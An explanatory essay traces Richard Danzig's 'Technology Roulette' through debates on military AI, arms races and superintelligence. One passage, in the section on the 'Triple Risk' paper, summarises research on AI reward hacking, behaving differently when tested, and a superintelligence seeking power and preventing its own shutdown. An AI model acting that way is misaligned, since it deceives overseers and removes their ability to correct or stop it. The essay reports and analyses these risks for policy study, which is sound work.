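# The Influence of Richard Danzig's "Technology Roulette" on Debates about an AI Arms Race

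## What "Technology Roulette" argued in 2018

*Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report by Richard Danzig, examines the accidents that armed forces should expect from new technology. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Danzig, a lawyer, was US Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001. His report covers artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) and autonomous systems (machines that act without step-by-step human direction). It is relevant to the debate about an AI arms race, a term commonly used for any competition between states over military AI, because Danzig described a danger in such competition that states face even if they win.

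In those years Danzig worked mainly as a consultant to US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, according to the notice for the University of Oxford's *Technology Roulette* seminar. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the report, said it was intended for the national security community. That community has long made technological superiority, meaning better military technology than any potential adversary has, an aim of policy. Danzig accepts this aim but objects that they treat superiority as if it were the same thing as security.

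### From superiority to loss of control

Danzig starts from the claim that it is most reasonable to expect accidents, sabotage and emergent effects from technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. A complex system has too many parts for one person to follow. Users of an opaque system cannot see why it behaves as it does. A novel system has no long record of use to learn from, and an interactive one affects other systems and responds to them. Emergent effects are results that no part of a system was designed to produce and that arise when parts, or whole systems, interact. For example, two rival air-defence networks that each follow a sensible rule for answering a radar signal might together escalate, though no engineer on either side wrote a rule for escalation.

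Interaction makes the problem grow faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the systems roughly quadruples the pairs an engineer would have to check, not counting interactions among three or more systems.

Danzig calls all of these outcomes "loss of control", a phrase he uses for any case where a technology does what its owner did not intend. He predicts that the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". Later writers on AI often use the phrase more narrowly, for an AI system that humans can no longer direct or stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a way to relate the two senses, which is to describe every loss of control in relation to someone's hierarchy of goals. A failure low in the hierarchy may leave the higher goals intact, or it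 may become permanent and spread upward, as on the Titanic, where the captain lost control of the ship and many passengers lost everything they were pursuing. Most of what Danzig has in mind can stay low in the hierarchy. His prediction that control will fail repeatedly is therefore fairly modest, though it would be startling if he meant the phrase in the narrow sense.

The next premise is that deterrence, in Danzig's terms, discourages malevolence but does nothing about inadvertence. Defenders of superiority say that better weapons deter attack, and Danzig accepts this as a strong justification. But deterrence works by convincing an adversary that retaliation would outweigh the gains from attacking, so it cannot prevent accidents, which nobody decides to have. The premise fits sabotage poorly, since a saboteur does make a choice and might fear the consequences. It holds fully only for accidents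 and emergent effects, the two harms that CNAS listed as beyond the reach of deterrence in its notice for the report's launch.

Danzig says that proliferation, the spread of a technology to other states and to non-state groups, "almost invariably" follows close behind innovation. As the number of owners grows, so does the number of interactions, and great destructive power passes to organisations whose safety standards are likely to be less ambitious and less well funded than American ones.

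To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a careful country runs a 1% risk each year of a serious accident with some technology, and five others copy the technology and run a 3% risk each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious accident somewhere rises from 1% to about 15% a year, even though the first country is as careful as before. It cannot ignore accidents in the other five, because pathogens and computer viruses cross borders.

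The claim about other states' standards is the weakest part of the argument, and Danzig presents it only as likely. But the argument does not depend on that claim. If the five copiers are as careful as the inventor, the combined risk in the example is still nearly 6%.

Danzig concludes from these premises that progress toward superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control. This assumes that an American advance leads others to acquire the same technology sooner. If rivals would have built it on the same schedule anyway, the American advance adds only the risks of America's own accidents and interactions.

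### The historical record

Danzig draws his evidence from three fields in which armed forces have long experience: nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems.

Danzig had already written about digital technology in "Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit", a 2014 CNAS report on America's dependence on insecure computer networks. At a panel on that report, quoted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he observed that technologists do not understand how people will use their technology, while policymakers do not understand how much it has changed things. He also advocated talks with Russia and China about the danger that uncertain computer systems pose to nuclear command and attack warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*. Two main themes of the 2018 report, opacity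 and cooperation with rivals, therefore came from his work on computer security. The 2018 report adds, from the digital case, that designers can build in control at the start, but once a country depends on a technology, regaining control is exceedingly costly and perhaps impossible.

Danzig treats nuclear weapons as a model of protection as well as a source of accidents. He told Breaking Defense, in *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, that they were easy to contain compared with AI and gene editing. A warhead cannot copy itself or rewrite the code that controls it. No one uses a warhead to decide whether to launch warheads, but commanders increasingly use computers to decide what to do with computer-guided weapons.

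Danzig's example of many failures compounding one another comes from outside these three fields. In 1914 the great powers had railways, telegraphs, quick-firing artillery, machine guns and a bureaucracy for mass mobilisation, but had never used them together on such a scale. Whoever mobilised first stood to gain, so every government was under pressure to move early. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals answered that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Historians still argue over how much the mobilisation plans contributed to the outbreak of war. The case still illustrates an emergent effect well, because nothing broke down. The railways ran as planned, and the trouble came from how the countries' plans interacted.

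Breaking Defense adds several more examples from "Danzig's work and other sources", without always saying which came from Danzig. In one, two nuclear bombs fell on North Carolina by accident and did not detonate. In another, a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll exceeded its predicted yield and exposed more than 600 people to radiation. These cases show that serious accidents happen in wealthy and careful organisations, but not how often, and a reader could take the North Carolina bombs as proof that safeguards work.

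### Risks without numbers

Danzig argues that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, and that there is no apparent way to eliminate them or even to stop them from growing.

Part of his reason is that military systems are hard to test. Developers can test a self-driving car on the roads where it will later work. A military system has to face an opponent who is trying to surprise it, and no test range can reproduce tactics that the enemy has kept secret, so the system will encounter some of them for the first time in battle. Danzig adds that the technologies are so opaque that "there's a limit to our understanding", even among very capable people.

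Danzig can consistently say that the risk is rising and that it is impossible to estimate, because we can know the direction of a change without knowing its size. More traffic on an icy road will bring more collisions, for example, even if no one can say how many. But an official who must choose between a faster programme and a safer one needs to weigh the risk of accident against the risk of falling behind, and Danzig gives no estimate of the first.

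### Humans in the loop

Danzig argues that keeping a human in the loop, the usual reassurance about autonomous weapons, is of "little and declining benefit". The phrase means that a person must approve a machine's action before the machine carries it out. Danzig's objection is that by the time a question reaches that person, the machine has usually determined everything that the answer depends on. The US military also had no full, formal definition of the phrase, according to an article from the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, nor of what it would take to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that a 2012 Defense Department directive required.

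In a hypothetical case, an officer must decide whether to approve a strike on six men in a street. The men are builders carrying pipes on their shoulders, but software analyzing drone footage classifies the pipes as rocket launchers, a confusion that Breaking Defense gives as a possible error of such software. A second program combines this label with other sensor data and places a hostile unit on the officer's map. A third detects no civilians within the blast radius. The officer works through the checklist conscientiously, finds that the rules of engagement allow the strike, and approves it. The officer could have vetoed the strike but had no information that would have prompted a veto.

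Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software misidentifies one target in a hundred. A reviewer with a separate source of information, such as a scout on the spot, might catch nine of every ten mistakes, leaving one wrongful strike per thousand targets. A reviewer who sees only the software's conclusions catches almost none, so the rate stays near one in a hundred, even though both reviewers are in the loop.

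"Technology Roulette" argued that human review becomes less useful as people rely more on computers for the information they are reviewing. Few pilots or ship's captains now see the enemy with their own eyes. They act on a picture that computers assemble from radar, satellite and drone data. They may also have too little time to correct a computer's mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer identified the jet as hostile and the operator did not override it in time.

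Later research suggests that even a separate source of information may not be enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people's tendency to favour an automated system's output despite evidence against it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" implies a safety that most deployed decision systems do not have. Both papers share Danzig's doubt about human oversight, but this does not show that either drew on his report.

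Danzig's claim that human approval brings "little" benefit still allows for some. An officer can refuse a strike for reasons that do not depend on the disputed facts, such as that it would be disproportionate or would widen a war. The need for approval also slows decisions, and delay is sometimes useful. He concludes that designers should stop counting on the person at the end to catch earlier errors, but he does not propose taking people out of the process.

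### What Danzig recommended

CNAS counts five recommendations in "Technology Roulette", all of which assume that failures will happen. The armed forces put immense energy into preparing for hostile acts. Danzig wants them to shift some of it to planning for accidents and unintended interactions, so that officials have considered how to respond before one happens.

He also wants the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to design for failure. He argues that engineers, who normally aim at effectiveness and efficiency, should give more weight to features that limit the damage when a system fails and help its users recover. One such feature is a built-in off switch. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, set it to shut down after a certain time. Danzig also urges wide use of red teams, groups that look for faults from outside. *Machine Failing*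 (2024), a later study of software in military accidents, supports the emphasis on design. In the cases it covers, choices by procurement officials and contractors had set the eventual users up to fail.

The report reproduces a checklist that puts some of this into practice. Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, used it before starting new programmes. Its questions include how long a major rival would need to weaponise the technology after learning of it, and whether the United States would regret the invention if someone leaked, stole or copied it. Others are whether foreign intelligence services might misread the programme, and whether defences could be developed before the offensive capability or alongside it. The checklist also covers what first-mover advantage, if any, would last once a competitor followed. Danzig put far more stress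 on this point in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the advantage in software security was "significant but perishable".

Danzig's most demanding recommendation is that the United States work with its opponents on agreed systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. This follows from his premise about proliferation. An escaped pathogen or a runaway program in a rival's laboratory could harm America, so the United States should help its opponents keep control of their technology. His precedent is nuclear arms control, which took laborious negotiation and gave imperfect results. But rivals now have hotlines and inspections, and there are nine nuclear powers, while many experts in the 1960s expected dozens.

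The nuclear precedent may not fully carry over, partly for reasons Danzig himself gives. He thinks nuclear weapons were the easier case, and inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a program. Helping a rival with safety also has a drawback, since a weapon that fails less often is a better weapon. The case for help is clearest for measures that add little to fighting power, such as a hotline or a duty to report an escaped pathogen.

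### What he left in place

Danzig recognises the imperatives behind the United States' pursuit of superiority, which CNAS describes as "an appropriate priority". He does not ask the country to stop that pursuit or accept parity with its rivals, nor does he call for a halt to work on AI or the other technologies he discusses. He treats a hostile machine intelligence of the kind familiar from films as an extreme case and considers ordinary error far more likely.

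Danzig claims that the measures he proposes would dampen the increase in accidents and moderate the consequences, but not that they would reverse the increase. He names no level of risk at which superiority would no longer be worth pursuing.

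## Defence analysts and officials who see haste as the main danger

Danzig presented "Technology Roulette" on 4 June 2018 at the Washington offices of CNAS, the think tank that had published it five days earlier. His host was Paul Scharre, who directed the think tank's technology programme and later argued at length that haste is the main danger in military AI. According to CNAS, the other speakers were General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Valerie Browning, who ran the Defense Sciences Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency; and Jeff Alstott, a programme manager at IARPA. Officials who help choose which technologies the government funds therefore heard the argument early, though speaking on the panel did not commit them to acting on it.

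The trade publication Breaking Defense covered the report that month with a headline about the "human in the loop". Readers who learned of the report there would have taken it mainly as a warning about autonomous weapons. One example in the article does concern haste. A cyber weapon exploits particular flaws in its target, so once the enemy starts to patch them, the attacker has to use the weapon soon or lose it.

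Open Philanthropy, which had funded the report in August 2017, later recommended a further $400,352 for CNAS so that Danzig could continue presenting his ideas to American officials and take them to national security leaders abroad. The grant is good evidence of an organised effort to reach policymakers, but not that the effort worked, since the foundation describes what Danzig intended to do and names no official he persuaded or decision he changed.

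In one respect, officials influenced Danzig. Matheny's checklist predates the report, so an IARPA manager who uses it is not following Danzig. Besides questions about rival states, it includes one about how long a terrorist group with al Qaeda's resources in the early 2000s would need to weaponise the technology. The answer can be very different for a state. A rival government might need five years to copy either a jet engine or an engineered virus, but a small group might manage only the virus. Other questions are whether design features could make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce, and whose opinion the proposer would particularly respect if that person served on a red team. This last question is shrewd because the proposer has to name a critic before knowing what the critic will find.

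DARPA had also begun work on a safeguard of the kind Danzig recommends. Its Safe Genes programme was trying to build off switches into altered DNA, for example by inserting genes that a certain enzyme triggers to suppress the others.

### Scharre's warning

Scharre's *Killer Apps* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019) responded to Vladimir Putin's 2017 declaration that the leading nation in AI would rule the world, and to the national AI initiatives that more than a dozen governments had since announced. Scharre argued that "the real danger" for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, not that the country will fall behind. He added that countries that rush in this way endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

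A false belief about a rival's progress is enough to cause haste. Suppose two states each plan three years of testing for a similar weapon, and each hears a false rumour that the other will finish in two. Both cut a year of testing, so neither gains a lead, and each ends up with a weapon it understands less well than it planned.

Danzig and Scharre differ on how much care would reduce the danger, which matters for policy. Scharre thinks care is most of the remedy. If every state tested thoroughly, much of the danger described in "Killer Apps" would disappear, but Danzig would still expect complex systems to interact in ways no one had foreseen.

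### Is there an arms race?

Scharre (2021) went further and denied that an AI arms race exists, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. The China specialist Elsa Kania had already questioned the phrase "arms race" in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), a month before Danzig's report came out.

Scharre takes his definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves simultaneous abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations. The growth must come from their military rivalry rather than domestic causes. The rivals must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 or 25%. By this definition, a country that modernises its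 forces to compete with a rival is not in an arms race unless its spending also grows abnormally fast.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race that concern rivalry, but says that AI does not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, or roughly 0.7% of a total above $700 billion.

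This figure is a share of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. To lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%, AI spending would have to rise by $35 billion in a single year, an eightfold increase. Scharre's conclusion therefore holds as long as the test is total military spending.

That conclusion is less safe for spending on AI alone. One of Scharre's classic arms races, between Britain and Germany before 1914, was a competition in warships, and a small budget for one kind of weapon can grow very fast. Harvard's Belfer Center has since reported an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion. If it doubled in seven years or less, it grew by more than 10% a year. But the starting figure for the whole world is lower than Bloomberg's figure for the United States alone, so the two estimates must cover different things. Scharre concedes that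 AI is hard to count because it is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

The arms race metaphor is still in use despite his criticism. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published an anthology that again challenges it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the race itself might be the greatest source of risk.

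### Competition without an arms race

Scharre does accept that there is a security dilemma, a situation in which the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. This is not always bad, since a state that feels less safe may be less inclined to attack. But if it responds with similar steps, both states can end up worse off. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

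Scharre thinks that AI could do similar harm by speeding up war. As deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' fully automated weapons made faster decisions than American weapons under human control, even if those decisions were bad. Each state would have reason to automate a little more to keep up, until battles moved too fast for political leaders to limit or end them. High-speed trading programs have similarly contributed to sudden stock market crashes, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator can impose such a halt on two armies, so the states would have to agree on one themselves.

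His other concern is a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals cut testing and safeguards to field a technology first. The checks that a military system should pass are usually called TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Machine learning makes these checks harder. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2017 that it was unclear whether engineers could verify and validate machine-learning systems with existing methods.

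Armed forces tolerate accidents more than most organisations do. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents accounted for almost a third of all deaths in the services. Training for war is dangerous, and commanders weigh the danger against the need to be ready, so Scharre does not present this tolerance as negligence.

### The Osprey and the citation of Danzig

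Scharre's main example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. Ospreys crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. One hazard was vortex ring state, in which an aircraft that descends too quickly sinks into the air its rotors have pushed down and loses lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this hazard but ran 33, under what government investigators called "schedule pressures". In April 2000 vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said afterwards that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

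The Osprey is strong evidence that a military programme short of time will skip tests and that people can die as a result. It is weaker evidence about rivalry between states, because the deadline was financial and Scharre mentions no foreign competitor.

Scharre separately writes that militaries might manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily without competition, but may accept more risk in order to field it before their competitors. He cites "Technology Roulette" for this claim, his only citation of it in the article, in an endnote without a page number. Danzig's executive summary does not mention skipped tests. Scharre's other support comes from companies that hurried to beat one another to market with self-driving cars and airliner software.

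Scharre had hosted the report's launch, and the endnote shows that he thought it relevant, but not that he took his view from Danzig. He had published a CNAS report on the operational risks of autonomous weapons in February 2016, more than two years before "Technology Roulette", and he adapted parts of the 2021 article from his own doctoral thesis. The two men were also connected through CNAS, where Danzig has served as a director. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the 2021 article.

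Scharre's concern about haste applies even though armed forces are slow, because a programme can take decades and still rush the stage at which faults should be found. He cites the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from first conception to first operational deployment but went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top buyer later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

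The US submarine force, which he mentions only in passing, is harder for him to explain. It and the Soviet force competed throughout the Cold War, but the US force has had extremely few accidents, while the Soviet and Russian force has had many more. Scharre credits strict American procedures, notably a programme called SUBSAFE. Rivalry therefore need not produce carelessness if an institution is determined to resist it. But the Navy set up SUBSAFE only after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard.

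### What Scharre would do

Scharre asks states to start with their own militaries, by spending more on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and by designing systems and training so that people keep effective control in combat. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and would perform as intended.

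He also wants states to reassure one another, for example by being open about how they test their systems, even if they keep technical details secret. Rivals may find costly signals, such as investment in safety research, more convincing than declarations, because a government that did not care about safety would be less likely to pay for them. He wants officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race", since such talk can lead other states to take shortcuts. He also suggests joint declarations, codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures. These resemble Danzig's proposal to work with opponents, though Danzig puts more weight on what to do after an accident.

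Kania's Defense One article contains a reason for caution about such agreements. She recalled that a United Nations group of experts had agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, but the process later failed, partly because the great powers wanted different things. Meanwhile, states went on violating the norms with impunity.

Scharre never proposed that the United States stop competing, and his later work gives more prominence to the competition. His 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* is about the contest for power through data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. He also co-wrote a later paper on a national AI action plan with seven others. CNAS introduces it by saying that strengthening and securing America's "AI dominance" is crucial for the country's security and economy.

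This is compatible with the 2021 article, in which he expected early adopters of AI to gain significant national advantages, but it is harder to reconcile with "Killer Apps". A country can pursue the lead and still test its weapons properly, until proper testing would mean losing the lead. "Killer Apps" implies that the country should test anyway, but the choice is harder for someone who considers dominance crucial.

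### The Georgetown researchers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University would have been a likely place for *Technology Roulette* to find an early following among researchers. Matheny founded CSET in 2019, after leaving IARPA, and Open Philanthropy also funded it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. CSET's researchers wrote about both accidents and haste, but they cited Scharre on these subjects.

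In the introduction to *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, Imbrie and Kania (2019) warn that military powers may rush to deploy systems that are "unsafe, untested, or unreliable". They then discuss failures, accidents and unexpected emergent behaviour, which are Danzig's subject, but they cite "Killer Apps", and the introduction does not refer to Danzig. It lists "Beyond the AI Arms Race", a 2018 essay by Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding on the dangers of zero-sum thinking, among articles that describe or dispute the arms race. Imbrie and Kania also acknowledge a risk of cooperation, since help with safety could let a rival deploy military AI sooner and use it more effectively.

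*AI Accidents*, a CSET brief by Arnold and Toner (2021), is the closest match to Danzig in substance. In one of its fictional scenarios, an American missile-defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects them, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. Arnold and Toner recommend that the government collect reports of accidents and near misses, and they suggest accident prevention as a possible subject for talks with China. Danzig had made similar proposals three years earlier.

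Yet they never name Danzig, even in their 54 endnotes. They list competitive pressure first among their risk factors and cite "Killer Apps" for it. They cite *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, for the danger of complex systems with opaque connections. Anyone who had read Perrow could have reached this part of Danzig's argument independently, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

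In "Thinking About Risks From AI" (*Lawfare*, 2019), Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student with a fellowship at Georgetown, and Allan Dafoe, who directed a centre for AI governance at Oxford, object to sorting the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. They argue that both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. They ask instead what made the situation dangerous, as one might ask why a slope became so steep rather than which skier set off the avalanche. Like Danzig, they use the railways of 1914 as an example, but they do not name him in the text, and historians had argued about those railways long before either publication.

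Their best evidence is a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too often would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More testing would not have removed either pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that changing one party's behaviour often leaves the risk much the same. If they are right, Scharre's advice to begin at home will not be enough without the agreements that he and Danzig both consider difficult.

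Toner made a point close to another of Danzig's premises at an event in March 2021, according to a transcript published by CNAS (2021). In answer to a question about the risks of military competition in AI, she began with proliferation and asked whether large countries would develop technologies that mostly help smaller actors. She did not mention Danzig in that answer. CSET as a whole did not stand for slowing down, and Transformer lists it among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's drive to stay ahead of China.

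### Danzig's own paper for CSET

The CSET publication that does cite "Technology Roulette" is Danzig's own *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). It compares machine learning with bureaucracies and markets, two older ways of processing more information than one mind can handle. DARPA sponsored most of the work. Matheny, Alstott and Dafoe took part in a workshop on it, and Toner and Imbrie read a draft closely. By then these researchers were clearly paying attention to Danzig, but they had already published the work described above.

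He cites his earlier report for failures that arise between people and machines. His main example is the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. The ship's computer system had correctly indicated that the aircraft was not military, but the captain concluded that it was. In the Patriot case of 2003, the computer was wrong and the operator trusted it, so it isn't safe either to always trust the machine or to always overrule it.

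Danzig adds the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed a few months after his report appeared. He attributes the crash to pilots who could not absorb the information they were getting from the software. He also says the software's recommendations were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that a faulty sensor had fed it wrong data. Arnold and Toner had used the same aircraft as their example of haste, because Boeing developed and certified it under extreme time pressure to compete with Airbus. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different remedies. A longer test programme might have exposed the reliance on a single sensor, but it would do less to help pilots who have seconds to decide which of several simultaneous alarms to believe.

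In the paper, Danzig also questions Scharre's main remedy, better testing before use, although he does not address Scharre directly. He doubts that this is the best way to control machines that keep learning once in use, because they may have changed since they passed the test. He would treat such machines more like junior officials, whom a bureaucracy puts on probation, supervises and audits, and then either promotes to wider duties or removes.

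Armies and civil services took centuries to develop these methods for people, and Danzig thinks governments will have to devise the equivalent for machines much faster. He describes current priorities as tons for developing and buying the technology, pounds for training its users, and ounces for training the people who will regulate it.

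## Writers who apply the argument to superintelligence

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, of the Center for AI Safety, quoted Danzig's report outside the context of defence policy, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. A later paper applied Danzig's title phrase to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields. Danzig had written about accidents that a country survives and can prepare for, but a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

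### A quotation about military competition

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside quote Danzig in their account of military competition to support the claim that technological superiority does not guarantee national security. Danzig makes almost the same claim, but they give a different reason for it. They argue that when rivals all improve their weapons, nobody gains much of an advantage and everyone is at greater risk. In their view, superiority does not guarantee security because rivals catch up, whereas Danzig thought that a country would have accidents even if it stayed ahead.

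All the quoted words are in the executive summary that CNAS published, so the quotation does not show that the three used the rest of the report. It also starts partway through a sentence and omits Danzig's words "the most reasonable expectation", so his expectation reads as an unqualified prediction.

Just before the quotation, they imagine military leaders who estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. They think rational leaders might take the gamble, since people at war often believe their existence is at stake. If autonomy removed all risk of defeat, a leader minimizing expected loss would refuse it only if extinction were at least about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). Most people would probably rate extinction as far more than ten times as bad, but a leader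 who expected defeat to destroy the nation might rate the two as equal.

In this example, losing control means extinction. The phrase must mean something else in Danzig's prediction, a few lines later, that the United States will lose control "on a number of occasions", because extinction can happen only once.

The survey also contains a fictional story that is much closer to Danzig, in which no machine has aims of its own. Rival armed forces automate more and more of their chains of command, although their leaders would prefer that everyone automated less. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began.

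### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against proposals for an American project to build superintelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended such a programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that would justify a race, and ask what else those assumptions imply.

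One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That state's military power would have to increase suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual increase. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because the winner could not dominate a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other is that states are rational, put their survival first and understand the consequences of superintelligence. A state that did not understand those consequences would have no motive to race.

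Under these assumptions, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways the United States might avoid this danger. China might not realise that superintelligence matters, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

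If the project did succeed, its builders might lose control of the result. Katzke and Futerman call the development of superintelligence, without consensus that people can control it, "an extreme case of 'technology roulette'", and cite Danzig's report. Like Danzig, they argue that a race makes losing control more likely, but do not estimate the probability. The race is justified by the assumption that superintelligence could overwhelm the strongest armed forces in the world. Such a system would also threaten the state that built it, so the same assumption implies that a loss of control would be as severe as possible. It also implies that a loss of control is more likely, because the sudden jump in ability that creates the advantage leaves engineers little time to adapt their methods of control. Racing also draws money and people away from that work, much as in Scharre's race to the bottom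 on safety.

Even a superintelligence under firm control would give the few people who ran it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

They describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth more than 10, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did, and trust would not help. The argument therefore depends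 on the dangers being great enough to make winning alone worse than mutual restraint. Someone who is confident that America could both control a superintelligence and govern itself well afterwards can reject the argument.

Danzig contributes little to this argument. Katzke and Futerman take their account of how a superintelligence might escape control from writers on AI such as Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith. They also say that a country can pursue a general technological lead, which was Danzig's concern, without racing to superintelligence.

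### The third risk in "Triple Risk"

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state in such a race could lose it, provoke a war, or contribute to humanity losing control of AI. Scholars of international relations know the dangers of defeat and war from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new. Rendall et al. consider any analysis that leaves it out "drastically incomplete".

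Their case for this third risk starts with how engineers train AI. Engineers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same behaviour in training, so good behaviour there does not reveal what a system will pursue later. Tests may not reveal it either, because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. Since power and resources help with almost any goal, a superintelligence might seek both and prevent people from switching it off. Even without hostility, it could do terrible harm by using resources that people need.

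A race would leave less time to solve these problems and make it harder for the United States and China to work on them together. It could also leave the decision to the least cautious developer.

None of the paper's 119 footnotes cites Danzig. At least seven cite Katzke and Futerman, and one of these refers to the page with the phrase "technology roulette", but to support the point that competition encourages programmers to loosen restraints. Rendall and colleagues also quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which says that if several powers gamble on losing control, the result is "global Russian roulette". Hendrycks certainly knew Danzig's report by then, but Russian roulette is too common an image to count as evidence of the report's influence.

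Rendall and colleagues most closely resemble Danzig in their recommendations. They reason that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has an interest in giving away any method that keeps AI to its intended goals. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Danzig had recommended similar help and also cited a nuclear precedent.

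### From many losses of control to one

Danzig wrote for the armed forces, and his broad sense of "loss of control" is consistent with military usage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) found that American defence documents apply the phrase to stolen information, near misses in air combat and weapons that an adversary has taken over. Definitions in AI policy are usually narrower, but they differ on whether people could regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for that possibility, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control.

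Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 would probably count as a deviation, and an engineered pathogen that escaped from a laboratory could be a bounded loss. Katzke and Futerman are mainly concerned with the strict kind. Danzig's publisher, CNAS (2025), warned in a commentary on the race for AGI that a superintelligence "could also escape human control entirely".

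The stronger claim needs evidence both that serious AI accidents will happen and that some could be impossible to recover from. For example, if the world had twenty serious AI accidents, each with an independent 1% chance of being impossible to recover from, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 18%. Danzig's history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks is a good reason to expect the twenty accidents, but it gives no evidence for the 1% chance, because the world recovered from every accident in it.

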